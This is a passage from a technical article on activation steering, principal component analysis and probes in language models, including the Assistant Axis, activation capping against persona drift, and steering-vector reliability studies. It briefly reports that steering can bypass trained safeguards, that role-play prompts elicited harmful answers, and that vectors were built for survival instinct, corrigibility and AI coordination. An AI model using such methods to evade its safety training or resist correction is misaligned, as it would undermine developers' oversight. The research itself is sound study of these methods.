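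Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average default activation minus the average of the fully in-character role vectors, rather than as the first component. The cosine between this axis and the first component (the dot product of the two as unit vectors) was above 0.71 at the middle layer. The two directions were therefore less than 45 degrees apart, which is far closer than two random directions would be in thousands of dimensions, but they were not the same. Both worked equally well in the experiments. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of averages because the first component may not separate the assistant from other characters in another model.

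Adding or subtracting the axis from the activations changed how the models behaved. When the researchers moved Qwen away from the assistant end and told it that it was an economist, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Without steering, it had answered that Alibaba developed it. Larger changes made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style. Moving the models towards the assistant end made them less likely to give harmful answers to prompts that told them to play a harmful character, which had succeeded 65–89% of the time without steering.

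The models also moved along the axis without intervention. In simulated conversations about coding or writing, they stayed near the assistant end, but they drifted away from it in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and in discussions of whether AI is conscious. Being far from the assistant end did not always mean bad behaviour. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from it, but only the demon gave many harmful answers.

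To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum value $\tau$ for the projection onto the axis $v$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\ 0)$$

If $\tau$ is 5 and an activation's projection is 3, the formula adds $2v$, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 8, nothing changes. This method is called activation capping, although here it sets a minimum. Capping activations at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful answers to the role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The layers and threshold were chosen because they did well on these same evaluations, so the effect on new prompts could be smaller. In one replayed conversation, Llama's original reply endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, its reply identified the user's messages as signs of serious distress.

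The axis seems to form before the model is trained as an assistant. Lu and colleagues fed the instruction-tuned Gemma's answers to the base model, which had only been pretrained, and the first principal components of the two models' role vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.93. Steering the base model towards the assistant end of the axis made it describe itself more often as a therapist or consultant and less often as having a religious purpose. Later training may therefore have built the assistant largely from helpful human characters that the model already represented.

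However, one axis may not work for all users. According to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), axes computed separately for different languages only partly align with the English one. The models' default position along the axis also varies by language, especially in languages with less training data, so a threshold set on English text may be wrong for other languages. Steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis produced more harmful responses than steering along the English axis.

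A shift along the axis can also be easy to misread. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies a similar axis, points out that adding a direction can move an activation along the axis simply because the direction and the axis have a high cosine similarity. If their cosine similarity is 0.8, adding 5 units of the direction raises the activation's projection onto the axis by 4, whatever the direction represents in the model.

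### Variance and importance

PCA ranks directions by variance, which depends on how often a feature occurs and how strongly the network represents it. Neither has to match how much the network relies on the feature. A feature present in half of all texts at strength 1 has a variance of 0.25. One present in a thousandth of them at strength 10 has a variance of only 0.1, even though it may decide the output whenever it appears. Unusual examples can also add a lot of variance, because variance squares distances. A single activation 50 units away from 99 others adds about 25 to the variance in its direction, which may be enough to make that direction the first component.

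In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) directly tested the connection between variance and importance. They trained a small network on lists of 32 zeros and ones to produce two outputs. The easy output copied one of the inputs, and the hard output indicated whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to produce both outputs perfectly on new lists, and both counted equally in its task.

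In the last layer before the outputs, the first two principal components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature appeared only in later components, so someone who saw only a plot of the first two would conclude that the network only copied an input. The easy feature's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had mastered it, while the network was learning the hard feature. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance but did not close it, so variance partly reflects the order in which a network learns features.

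### Directions that PCA cannot return

Principal components are always perpendicular, but a network's features need not be. Suppose two features vary independently and by the same amount, and their directions, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.87)$, are 60 degrees apart. The first component is then $(0.87, 0.5)$, halfway between them, and the second is perpendicular to that. The first measures roughly the sum of the two features and the second their difference, so neither component matches a feature. This is one way an edit to a picture could change two things at once.

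The number of principal components is also limited. An activation with 5,000 numbers has at most 5,000 of them, so if the network stores more features than that in superposition, PCA can't give each its own direction. In the earlier example of superposition, three features lie at 120 degrees to each other in a plane. If they vary independently and equally, the variance is the same in every direction of the plane. The two perpendicular directions PCA returns are then arbitrary, and nothing in the result shows that there were three features.

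### Waves that come from the method

PCA can also produce patterns that look meaningful but are not. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn's demonstration that data that change smoothly over time or space tend to produce wave-shaped components, even if nothing in the data oscillates. Signals that differ only in when they start have the same effect. In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) shifted 1,000 copies of a single vector by random amounts and found that the main components were almost pure sine and cosine waves.

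The waves come from the covariance matrix. If all shifts are equally likely and the signal wraps around at the ends, the covariance between two positions depends only on the distance between them. Sines and cosines are eigenvectors of every such matrix, whatever the original signal. Very different data can therefore give the same components, and plotting one wave against another draws a smooth curve or a loop. Even a random walk in a high-dimensional space produces such curves.

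Language model activations often come in a natural order, such as successive tokens in a text or successive stages of training, and neighbours in that order tend to be similar. An arc in a plot of the first two components may reflect only that similarity. Researchers can check whether the same arc appears when they run PCA on artificial data that are just as smooth but have no other structure. They can also change the activations and see how the model's output changes, as Nanda and colleagues did with the circles in their addition network.

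## How is a steering vector made, and how well does it work?

Probes and PCA leave a model's activations as they are. Activation steering changes them while the model runs, by adding a fixed vector $v$ to the residual stream at one layer:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering, and a negative $\alpha$ steers in the opposite direction. The model's weights stay the same, so a developer can turn steering on or off, or change its strength, for each request.

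### From pairs of sentences to a changed review

Suppose a researcher wants a model to write more positive restaurant reviews. The usual way to make the vector takes four steps:

1. Write contrastive pairs, such as "The soup was delicious" and "The soup was disgusting", which should differ only in sentiment.
2. Run the model on every text and save the activation at one layer, for example at the last token.
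3. Subtract the negative activation from the positive one in each pair, and average the differences over all $n$ pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\right)$$

4. Try several layers and strengths on new prompts, and keep the combination that changes the sentiment most without spoiling the text.

(PCA or a probe can also supply $v$.) Here are three pairs for an imaginary model whose activations have only three numbers:

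| Positive text | Activation | Negative text | Activation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was delicious | (5, 2, 1) | The soup was disgusting | (1, 1, 1) | (4, 1, 0) |
| We loved the waiter | (6, 0, 3) | We hated the waiter | (2, 1, 3) | (4, −1, 0) |
| What a wonderful lunch! | (4, 3, 5) | What a dreadful lunch | (0, 3, 2) | (4, 0, 3) |

The average difference is $v = (4, 0, 1)$. Subtracting within pairs removes what the two texts share, such as the soup, and averaging cancels the stray differences in the second number. The third pair also differs in an exclamation mark, which leaves a 1 at the end of $v$. Adding pairs without this mistake would shrink that number. If every positive text ended in an exclamation mark, adding more pairs would not remove the 1, and the vector would make the model's output both more positive and more excited.

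Now the model has written "The desserts were very", and its activation is $(1, 2, 2)$. Suppose the later layers produce "tasty" if the first number is above 3 and "bland" otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.25$ the activation becomes $(2, 2, 2.25)$ and the model still writes "bland". With $\alpha = 1$ it becomes $(5, 2, 3)$ and the model writes "tasty". A strength of 1 moves the average negative activation exactly onto the average positive one. With $\alpha = 10$ the activation is $(41, 2, 12)$, which is unlike anything the later layers processed in training, so they may produce nonsense.

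Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, report a similar real case using a small version of GPT-2. The sentence "the desserts were very bland" did not change at strengths of 0.5 and 1, but "bland" became "tasty" at 1.5 and 2. Steering toward negative sentiment was less smooth. "The taste is excellent!" stayed the same at 0.5 and 1, became "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter" at 1.5, and became "the taste is unpleasant" at 2. Higher strengths often made the model repeat words or phrases.

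### How the method developed

Adding the difference between vectors to change an output is an old idea. Word-vector arithmetic used it to get from "king" to "queen", and in 2016 researchers found a direction in image generators that made faces smile. GANSpace later used PCA to find many such directions. In 2019, Plug and Play Language Models altered a language model's activations while it generated text, but this required a separate classifier and repeated passes through the model.

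Subramani and colleagues used the name "steering vector" for a vector that makes a model produce one particular sentence. They started from random numbers and adjusted them by gradient descent to make the sentence as probable as possible under GPT-2, whose weights they kept fixed. Adding a vector of 768 numbers in the middle of the model, at the first step only, was enough to recover sentences of up to 128 tokens almost word for word. To change a sentence's sentiment, they averaged the vectors of 100 positive sentences and those of 100 negative ones, took the difference between the two averages, and added a multiple of it to the sentence's vector.

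Activation Addition makes a steering vector without gradient descent. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-2-XL on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations near the start of a new prompt. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

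Making such a vector takes only two short runs of the model, but a single pair of prompts cannot average out accidental differences between them. Pairing "Love" with a blank instead of "Hate" gave a vector with no useful effect. Turner and colleagues searched for pairs that worked and, for each, published the most convincing of three completions, so their examples show what steering can do but not how well it usually works.

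In Inference-Time Intervention, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used linear probes to decide where to steer. They trained one on each attention head of the model LLaMA 7B to separate true from false answers to questions about common misconceptions. The probes on many heads did no better than chance, while the best probe was 83.3% accurate. Li and colleagues then shifted the outputs of only the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. The shift in each head was $\alpha$ times the standard deviation of its activations along the chosen direction. For example, with $\alpha = 15$ and a standard deviation of 0.2, the shift would be 3.

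Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, worked in the residual stream and averaged over hundreds of pairs, as in the recipe above. Both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, one followed by "A" and the other by "B", so they differ in a single token. They added the vector at every position after the user's prompt. One vector was for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 called it "a great idea" with the vector added and advised against it with the vector subtracted.

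Also in 2023, Zou, Hendrycks and others introduced the name "representation engineering" for work that reads and changes concepts through directions in this way.

### Choosing the layer and the strength

Researchers have no formula for the best layer, so they try them all. Panickssery and colleagues found that steering had the largest effect around layer 13 of 32 for all seven behaviours in the smaller Llama 2 model they tested. In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, a vector about weddings worked best at layer 6, where it raised the share of texts mentioning weddings from about 2% to over 90%. Subramani and colleagues had almost complete success at layers 6 and 7 of 12 but very little at the model's input or just before its output. They suspect that the input vectors hold only simple information about words, and that too little computation remains near the output.

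PCA can hint at which layers to steer. When Panickssery and colleagues used it to plot the activations for their answer letters, "A" and "B" formed separate groups throughout the model. Answers that matched the behaviour separated from the others only after about a third of the layers, often quite suddenly from one layer to the next. A vector made at layer 13 also worked when they added it at other layers, and sometimes worked better at earlier ones, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. By then the model may have already used the information that the vector changes.

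Values of $\alpha$ are hard to compare across studies because the vectors differ in length. Turner and colleagues typically used values of up to 15, whereas Panickssery and colleagues, who rescaled their vectors to a common length, mostly used 1 or 2. In every study, the quality of the output falls if $\alpha$ is too high. With $\alpha$ set to 100, a wedding vector made GPT-2-XL write "I don't know what i n the being of it".

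Steering can also be too strong even when the text stays fluent. Li and colleagues scored answers for being both truthful and informative, and this score rose with $\alpha$ and then fell. At high strengths, LLaMA more often answered "I have no comment", which is truthful but rarely helpful. The best value of $\alpha$ depends on how much a user minds a false answer compared with an unhelpful one, so Li and colleagues could not name a single best value.

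### Removing a direction

A researcher can also remove a direction $d$ by subtracting $(h\cdot d)\,d$ from each activation $h$, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT. This sets every projection onto $d$ to zero, so differences between texts along $d$ are no longer available to later layers. Adding a vector preserves those differences because it moves every activation by the same amount.

Zero is not always a neutral value, however. Suppose positive reviews have a projection of about 6 and negative ones about 4. Removing the direction moves both to 0, which is much further from the positive reviews than the negative ones ever were. To make the activation neutral, one can move its projection to the midpoint, 5, instead:

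$$h' = h - \big((h-\mu)\cdot d\big)\,d$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the positive and negative means. In the example from the first section, removing the direction turns $(4, 1, 6)$ into $(2, -3, 2)$. Lowering the projection from 6 to 5 changes the vector much less, to about $(3.67, 0.33, 5.33)$.

### When steering fails or reverses

A steering vector that works on average can fail on many individual prompts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024) found that the effect varied greatly between inputs and, for several concepts, disappeared after reasonable changes to the prompt. How well steering worked depended mostly on the dataset and much less on the model.

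In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for the reason in the activations. He made vectors for 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and attitudes, using 250 pairs for each, and tested them on 500 other questions. One set, for example, includes a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. The model gives each answer a score, and Braun measured how much steering raised the score of the intended answer relative to the other answer. If the intended answer is 2 points behind before steering and 0.5 behind afterwards, the effect is 1.5.

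The average effect was positive, but the scores moved the wrong way on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, and was around half for the six datasets that were hardest to steer. This measure includes movements too small to change the answer, so it overstates how often a user would notice a reversal.

Steering is unreliable partly because a vector can change more than the intended behaviour. Braun reports that Tan and colleagues traced some of the unreliability to models' preferences for particular answers, such as "A" over "B" or "Yes" over "No". Suppose a vector raises the intended answer by 1 point but also raises "Yes" by 2 points relative to "No". The total effect is $1 + 2 = 3$ when the intended answer is "Yes" and $1 - 2 = -1$ when it is "No". If half the questions are of each kind, the average effect is 1, even though steering works against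 the intended answer on half of them.

Braun found two geometric properties of the training pairs that predict how well a steering vector will work. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between $v$ and the differences averaged to produce it. For example, the differences $(4, 3)$ and $(4, -3)$ average to $(4, 0)$, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with that average. The differences $(1, 4.9)$ and $(1, -4.9)$ are just as long, but they average to $(1, 0)$, which resembles neither of them, and their cosine similarity with it is only 0.2.

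In the datasets that were easiest to steer, a typical difference was about twice as long as $v$, and in the hardest it was more than four times as long, because the differences largely cancelled when averaged. Since $v$ is the average of the differences, their average projection onto its direction equals its length. A typical difference was therefore at an angle of roughly 60 degrees to $v$ in the easiest datasets and more than 75 degrees in the hardest, so even a vector that steers well only roughly represents its individual pairs.

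The other predictor is how clearly the positive and negative activations separate along $v$. Braun divides the distance between the two groups' average projections by their typical spread:

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(s_+^2+s_-^2)}}$$

Here $m$ is a group's average projection and $s$ is its standard deviation. If the averages are 1 and $-1$ and both standard deviations are 0.25, $d'$ is 8 and the groups hardly overlap. If both standard deviations are 1 instead, $d'$ is 2 and many activations from one group lie among those of the other. Adding the same vector to every activation then moves some too far and others not far enough.

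Vectors that scored higher on either measure tended to have larger effects and fewer reversals. A developer can compute both measures from the training pairs and discard an unpromising vector before steering with it.

Collecting more pairs would probably not have improved the weak vectors much, because for most datasets 150 pairs already gave a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to one made from 500. Braun also tried seven designs for the pairs, some of which added instructions or worked examples to the questions, and none was consistently better. Vectors made from different designs for the same behaviour sometimes had a cosine similarity as low as 0.07, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

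He concludes that some behaviours do not correspond to one direction across all inputs. The evidence fits this explanation, but the problem could also lie in the test, since all seven designs were tested on questions in the same format, with the same answer letters and words. The experiments also used only one model, Llama 2 7B. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, expect the results to hold for other methods that add a fixed vector, but are unsure about methods that transform each activation differently.

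### Side effects

Early studies reported that steering did little damage. Panickssery and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and wrote that their vectors did not significantly affect its performance. Without steering, the model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. With vectors added or subtracted, the average was between 0.57 and 0.65. But they had cut each question to two options, so guessing would give 0.5, and a fall from 0.63 to 0.57 removes nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing.

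Fluency can suffer more. Turner and colleagues used a vector made from "Love" and "Hate" to steer Llama 3 8B toward positive continuations of negative film reviews. The success rate rose from 42% to 67%, but the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts it, rose from 6.1 to 15.2. They also warn that steering may bypass safeguards trained into a model.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues made the broadest comparison so far in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026). They tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models using SteerScope, their evaluation suite released in October 2026. Its 15 measures include how strongly a target concept appears in the text, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, and whether the effect carries over to other languages. For methods with an adjustable strength, they tested a range of values, because any method can look harmless at a low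 strength and effective at a high one.

Side effects generally grew with the intended effect. At low strengths, steering sometimes improved a model's other abilities, but these gains disappeared or turned into losses when Yang and colleagues reversed the vector's direction. The side effects therefore depended on what the vector represented, not merely on the disturbance to the activations.

The table compares three methods on the smaller model. Prompting here means adding a short instruction, written by another language model, before the user's request. A-PSR learns its directions by training and adjusts the strength for each token. GPT-4o mini scored the concept, relevance and fluency of each answer from 0 to 2. The figures are changes from the unsteered model. "Other" is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

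| Method | Gain in concept (English / other) | Loss of relevance (English / other) | Loss of fluency (English / other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |

Steering with the mean difference made the concept only slightly more noticeable and reduced both relevance and fluency by almost as much. In other languages the concept appeared just as strongly, but the losses more than doubled, so a developer who checked only for the concept would miss most of the harm.

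These figures may understate how well the mean difference works. For methods that use a single layer, Yang and colleagues steered at layer 20 in both models, and the smaller model has only 26 layers. Earlier studies found that steering vectors lose much of their effect in a model's later layers. The mean difference also needed far fewer examples than A-PSR, keeping much of its effect when made from only a few.

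### Is steering better than prompting?

Adding a vector for weddings has a different effect from putting the word "weddings" in the prompt. Turner and colleagues compared how well GPT-2-XL predicted ordinary sentences under each treatment. Both made it better at predicting sentences about weddings, with the vector lowering perplexity by 12.5% and the word by 11%. On unrelated sentences, the word raised perplexity by 13%, while the vector made almost no difference. The comparison is limited, however, because a single word in front of a sentence is a crude prompt.

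Steering has had mixed results when compared with better prompts. Li and colleagues compared steering with few-shot prompting, which puts examples of good answers before the question. The combined score for truthful and informative answers was 30.5% for LLaMA alone, 43.5% with steering, 49.5% with the examples and 51.4% with both. Panickssery and colleagues instructed Llama 2 13B to show each of seven behaviours. The vector alone had more effect than the instruction alone for four of them, and the two together gave the highest score for five. For sycophancy, adding the vector slightly lowered the score with or without the instruction.

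SteerScope's results favour prompting more clearly. In both Gemma models, any activation steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall. This includes the larger model, where layer 20 is close to the middle. Some steering methods beat prompting on older tests such as AxBench, which measure fewer side effects.

The overall result weights eleven kinds of side effect equally, though few developers would care about them all equally. A developer who needs a concept to appear as strongly as possible might still choose A-PSR and accept less relevant answers. Developers can also change the strength of steering gradually, which is hard to do by rewording an instruction. But given these results, prompting is the sensible method to try first with a model that follows instructions well.

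## When do PCA, mean differences and probes give the same direction?

A researcher can compute a mean difference, a principal component or the weights of a probe from the same set of contrastive pairs, and then use any of them to monitor or steer a model. The three directions can range from identical to nearly orthogonal. How closely they agree depends on the length of the mean difference relative to the variation around it, and on the directions of that variation.

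### How centring removes the mean difference

The two activations in pair $i$ differ by $\delta_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$, and these differences have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The mean-difference direction is $\mu$. Ordinary PCA centres the differences by subtracting $\mu$ from each, which removes what the pairs have in common. Its first component is therefore the top eigenvector of $\Sigma$, the direction along which the differences vary most.

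There are two ways to keep $\mu$. A researcher can skip the centring, or she can multiply each difference by a random sign before running PCA. Random signs bring the average close to zero, so centring has almost nothing to remove. They don't affect the products $\delta_i\delta_i^\top$, because two minus signs cancel. Either way, PCA returns the top eigenvector of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\delta_i^\top = \Sigma + \mu\mu^\top .$$

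Along any direction $u$, this matrix measures the variance of the differences plus $(\mu\cdot u)^2$, the square of their mean along $u$. The top component can therefore be a direction along which the differences vary a lot, or one along which nearly all of them point the same way.

Take the four differences $(5, 3)$, $(5, -3)$, $(3, 3)$ and $(3, -3)$. Their average is $\mu = (4, 0)$, and they deviate from it by 1 horizontally and by 3 vertically, so

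$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma + \mu\mu^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 17 & 0 \\ 0 & 9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Centred PCA returns the vertical axis, since the variance is 9 along that axis and 1 along the horizontal. Uncentred PCA returns the horizontal axis and agrees with the mean difference. If $\mu$ is shortened to $(2, 0)$ with the same variances, the uncentred matrix becomes $\mathrm{diag}(5, 9)$, and both versions of PCA return the vertical axis, perpendicular to the mean difference. Uncentred PCA switches axes when $1 + |\mu|^2 = 9$, or $|\mu| = \sqrt 8 \approx 2.83$.

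The switch is abrupt only because $\mu$ lies exactly along one of the axes of variation. If $\mu$ points halfway between the two axes, the first component turns towards $\mu$ gradually as $\mu$ gets longer. The angle between them is 32° when $\mu$ has length 2, 13° at length 4, and 4° at length 8.

Real differences can be much longer than their mean $\mu$, typically more than four times as long in the datasets that Braun found hardest to steer. The average squared length of the differences is $|\mu|^2$ plus their total variance, so the total variance in those datasets was at least about $15|\mu|^2$. Whether uncentred PCA would find $\mu$ depends on how that variance is spread across directions. If it were spread evenly over 1,000 directions, the variance along each would be $0.015|\mu|^2$, and with enough pairs the first component would be very close to $\mu$. If a tenth of the variance lay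 along one direction perpendicular to $\mu$, the variance along that direction would be $1.5|\mu|^2$, and it would probably be the first component.

"PCA of the differences" can thus mean two different calculations. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) include both in EasySteer, their software for steering language models. One option applies PCA directly to the differences. The other centres each pair on its own midpoint, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did to find their gender direction. Each pair then contributes half its difference, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the average is exactly zero and subtracting it does not remove $\mu$.

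### Why well-matched pairs help

The variation in $\Sigma$ comes from everything that differs within a pair apart from the property under study. If $a$ and $b$ are the same entry of the two activations in a pair, the variance of their difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(a-b) = \mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b).$$

Suppose one entry depends on a text's topic and has a variance of 9 among positive and negative texts alike. If the researcher pairs the texts at random, the difference in this entry has a variance of 18. If she pairs texts on similar topics, so that the two values have a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls to $18 - 16.2 = 1.8$. Suppose also that the property shifts another entry by 2 on average, with a variance of 1, so that this entry has a total of $2^2 + 1 = 5$ in the uncentred matrix. PCA with random signs will then return the topic direction for random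 pairs and the property direction for matched pairs.

Shuffling the pairs changes $\Sigma$ but not the mean difference $\mu$, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the two averages.

Pairing is no help at all if the researcher has no labels and subtracts activations chosen at random. The covariance of such differences is twice the covariance of the activations, and doubling a matrix doesn't change its eigenvectors. She might as well run PCA on the activations themselves. With equally many positive and negative texts, their covariance is

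$$C = W + \tfrac14\,\mu\mu^\top,$$

where $W$ is the covariance within each group, assumed here to be the same for both. The mean difference now counts for only a quarter as much. With $W = \mathrm{diag}(1, 9)$ and $\mu$ along the first axis, $\mu$ has to be longer than $\sqrt{32}$, about 5.7, before PCA returns it.

PCA can return the wrong direction even when the two texts in each pair differ only in the answer letter, as in the multiple-choice pairs of Panickssery and colleagues. The letter that shows the behaviour is sometimes "A" and sometimes "B". Let $b$ be the part of the difference due to the behaviour and $a$ the part due to the letter. Half the differences are then $b + a$ and half are $b - a$. Their mean is $b$, as intended, but the uncentred matrix is $aa^\top + bb^\top$. If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and $a$ is longer, PCA returns the direction for the letter, whether or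 not the signs of the differences are randomised.

Varying an accidental feature at random therefore protects the mean difference but not PCA. To protect both, the researcher has to keep the feature out of every difference, for example by ending both texts in each pair with the same token.

### The representation engineering recipe

Random signs may look like a technicality, but they are part of the best-known method that uses PCA on language models. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, call it linear artificial tomography, after the scans used in brain imaging. It works as follows:

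1. Put each text into a template that brings out the property. For a concept such as happiness, the template asks the model to consider the amount of happiness in a scenario and stops just before the model would state the amount. For a behaviour such as honesty, the same statement follows an honest and a dishonest instruction, as in the training data for deception probes.
2. Save the activations. For a concept, this is usually the activation at the last token. For a behaviour, it is the activation at every token of the model's response.
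3. Subtract the activations within each pair and normalise the differences.
4. For a behaviour, reverse the sign of every other difference.
5. Run PCA and keep the first component, which Zou and colleagues call the reading vector.
6. Use labelled examples to decide which end of the reading vector stands for more of the property.

Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough. Normalising commonly means scaling every difference to length one, which keeps a few large differences from determining the result. Suppose nine differences are $(1, 0)$ and one is $(0, 10)$. The uncentred matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(0.9, 10)$, so the first component lies along the single outlier. After scaling, the matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(0.9, 0.1)$, and the first component lies along the other nine differences.

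For honesty, the reading vector distinguished new examples of the two instructions with over 90% accuracy. But step 4 discards the researcher's knowledge of which activation in each pair came from the honest instruction, so PCA needs labels again in step 6 to recover the sign. The mean difference uses that knowledge from the start.

PCA has a clearer advantage for concepts, where Zou and colleagues mostly pair unlabelled texts at random. Apart from the normalisation, this amounts to PCA on the activations, as shown above, so it works only if the texts differ more in the concept than in anything else. The template seems to help with that, since the reading vector became much less accurate at judging which of two scenarios was happier when Zou and colleagues left it out. They also report that a small share of runs did much worse than average on question-answering tests, which they attribute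 to samples whose superficial features dominated the first component.

### Is the mean difference the best steering vector?

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, argue that researchers should prefer the mean difference. They look for the vector $v$ that brings each negative activation as close as possible to its positive partner, as measured by the average squared distance. For any $v$,

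$$\mathbb{E}\,|h^+ - (h^- + v)|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,|\delta - \mu|^2 + |\mu - v|^2 .$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $v$, and the second is zero when $v = \mu$. The mean difference therefore gives the smallest average squared distance for any set of pairs. In the earlier example with $\mu = (2, 0)$, the average squared distance is 14 without steering and 10 after adding $\mu$. Adding $(0, 3)$, a vector along the first principal component, raises it to 23.

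This statement is about distances between activations. An error of one unit counts equally in every direction, including directions that have no effect on later layers. Experiments are needed to determine whether the mean difference also changes behaviour the most.

Im and Li also use an idealised case to show what is wrong with PCA. Suppose every positive activation is its negative partner plus the same vector $v^*$. The mean difference then equals $v^*$, but the differences don't vary, so there is no direction of greatest variance and the first principal component is undefined.

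That argument assumes centred differences with their original signs. If every difference equals $v^* = (3, 4)$ and the researcher reverses the sign of every other one, half the vectors are $(3, 4)$ and half are $(-3, -4)$. They vary only along $(0.6, 0.8)$, the direction of $v^*$, with a standard deviation of 5, the length of $v^*$. PCA therefore recovers $v^*$ except for its sign. Zou and colleagues specify this sign reversal for behaviours, but the formula that Im and Li give for representation engineering omits it. The objection is correct for centred PCA without sign reversal, but it does not apply to Zou and colleagues' full method.

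Im and Li then compared four kinds of vector by steering a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model at layer 13. They tested seven behaviours with two-choice questions. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the steered model preferred the answer that showed the behaviour. Corrigibility means accepting correction or changes by developers, and one-boxing is a choice in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory.

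| Behaviour | Mean difference | PCA of differences | PCA of activations | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 74 | 48 | 48 | 52 |
| Corrigibility | 90 | 68 | 62 | 82 |
| One-boxing | 64 | 48 | 50 | 50 |
| Refusing requests | 90 | 64 | 66 | 80 |
| Self-awareness | 80 | 32 | 32 | 36 |
| Survival instinct | 64 | 58 | 58 | 44 |
| Wealth seeking | 62 | 56 | 56 | 54 |

The mean difference scored highest for every behaviour. When Im and Li plotted the activations for corrigibility, positive and negative examples separated clearly along the mean difference and the classifier's direction, but hardly at all along the component from PCA of differences. Centring would produce this result because it removes the mean difference before PCA. The answer letters would also produce it, since the pairs follow the design of Panickssery and colleagues, in which the two prompts end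 in different letters. If the letters were the cause, reversing signs might not have helped.

Part of the gap may come from the vectors' lengths rather than their directions. Im and Li scaled both PCA vectors to length one, kept the mean difference at its natural length, and multiplied each by at most 3. Following Li and colleagues, they scaled the classifier's vector by the standard deviation of the activations along it. For corrigibility, this vector pointed in a similar direction to the mean difference but was much shorter. A fairer test of direction would give all the vectors the same length, or allow each one as large a multiplier as it needs.

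The results were more mixed when the model wrote free answers. GPT-4 rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour from 1 to 10, and Im and Li measured the gap in ratings between adding and subtracting the vector. The mean difference had the largest gap for four behaviours, and the classifier for the other three. For corrigibility, the gap was 7.58 points with the classifier and 2.28 with the mean difference, which the theorem gives no reason to expect.

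When the model already preferred the intended answer, adding the mean difference lowered the average probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, by between 7 and 53 percentage points. Adding the classifier's vector raised it for all seven, by between 1 and 12 points. The theorem covers only adding $v$ to a negative activation. Adding $\mu$ to an activation that is already positive moves it the same distance further, into a region the pairs contain no information about. The classifier's vector may have done better simply because it was shorter.

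### Why a probe points in a different direction

A probe has a different aim from either method. It looks for the direction along which the two groups overlap least, so it has to consider the spread within each group as well as the distance between their averages. For a direction $w$, the separation in standard deviations is

$$d'(w) = \frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top W w}},$$

where $W$ is again the covariance within each group. This is the measure that Braun used to predict how well a vector would steer. Linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, finds the $w$ that maximises it:

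$$w = W^{-1}\mu .$$

To see why, we can rescale the space so that each group spreads equally in every direction. The best direction is then the line from one average to the other, and undoing the rescaling turns it into $W^{-1}\mu$.

Suppose the first of two numbers in an activation is 1 higher on average for French texts than for English ones, and the second has the same average for both. Within each language both numbers have a variance of 1, and because both also depend on the length of the text, their correlation is 0.8:

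$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mu = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{-1}\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 2.78 \\ -2.22 \end{pmatrix}.$$

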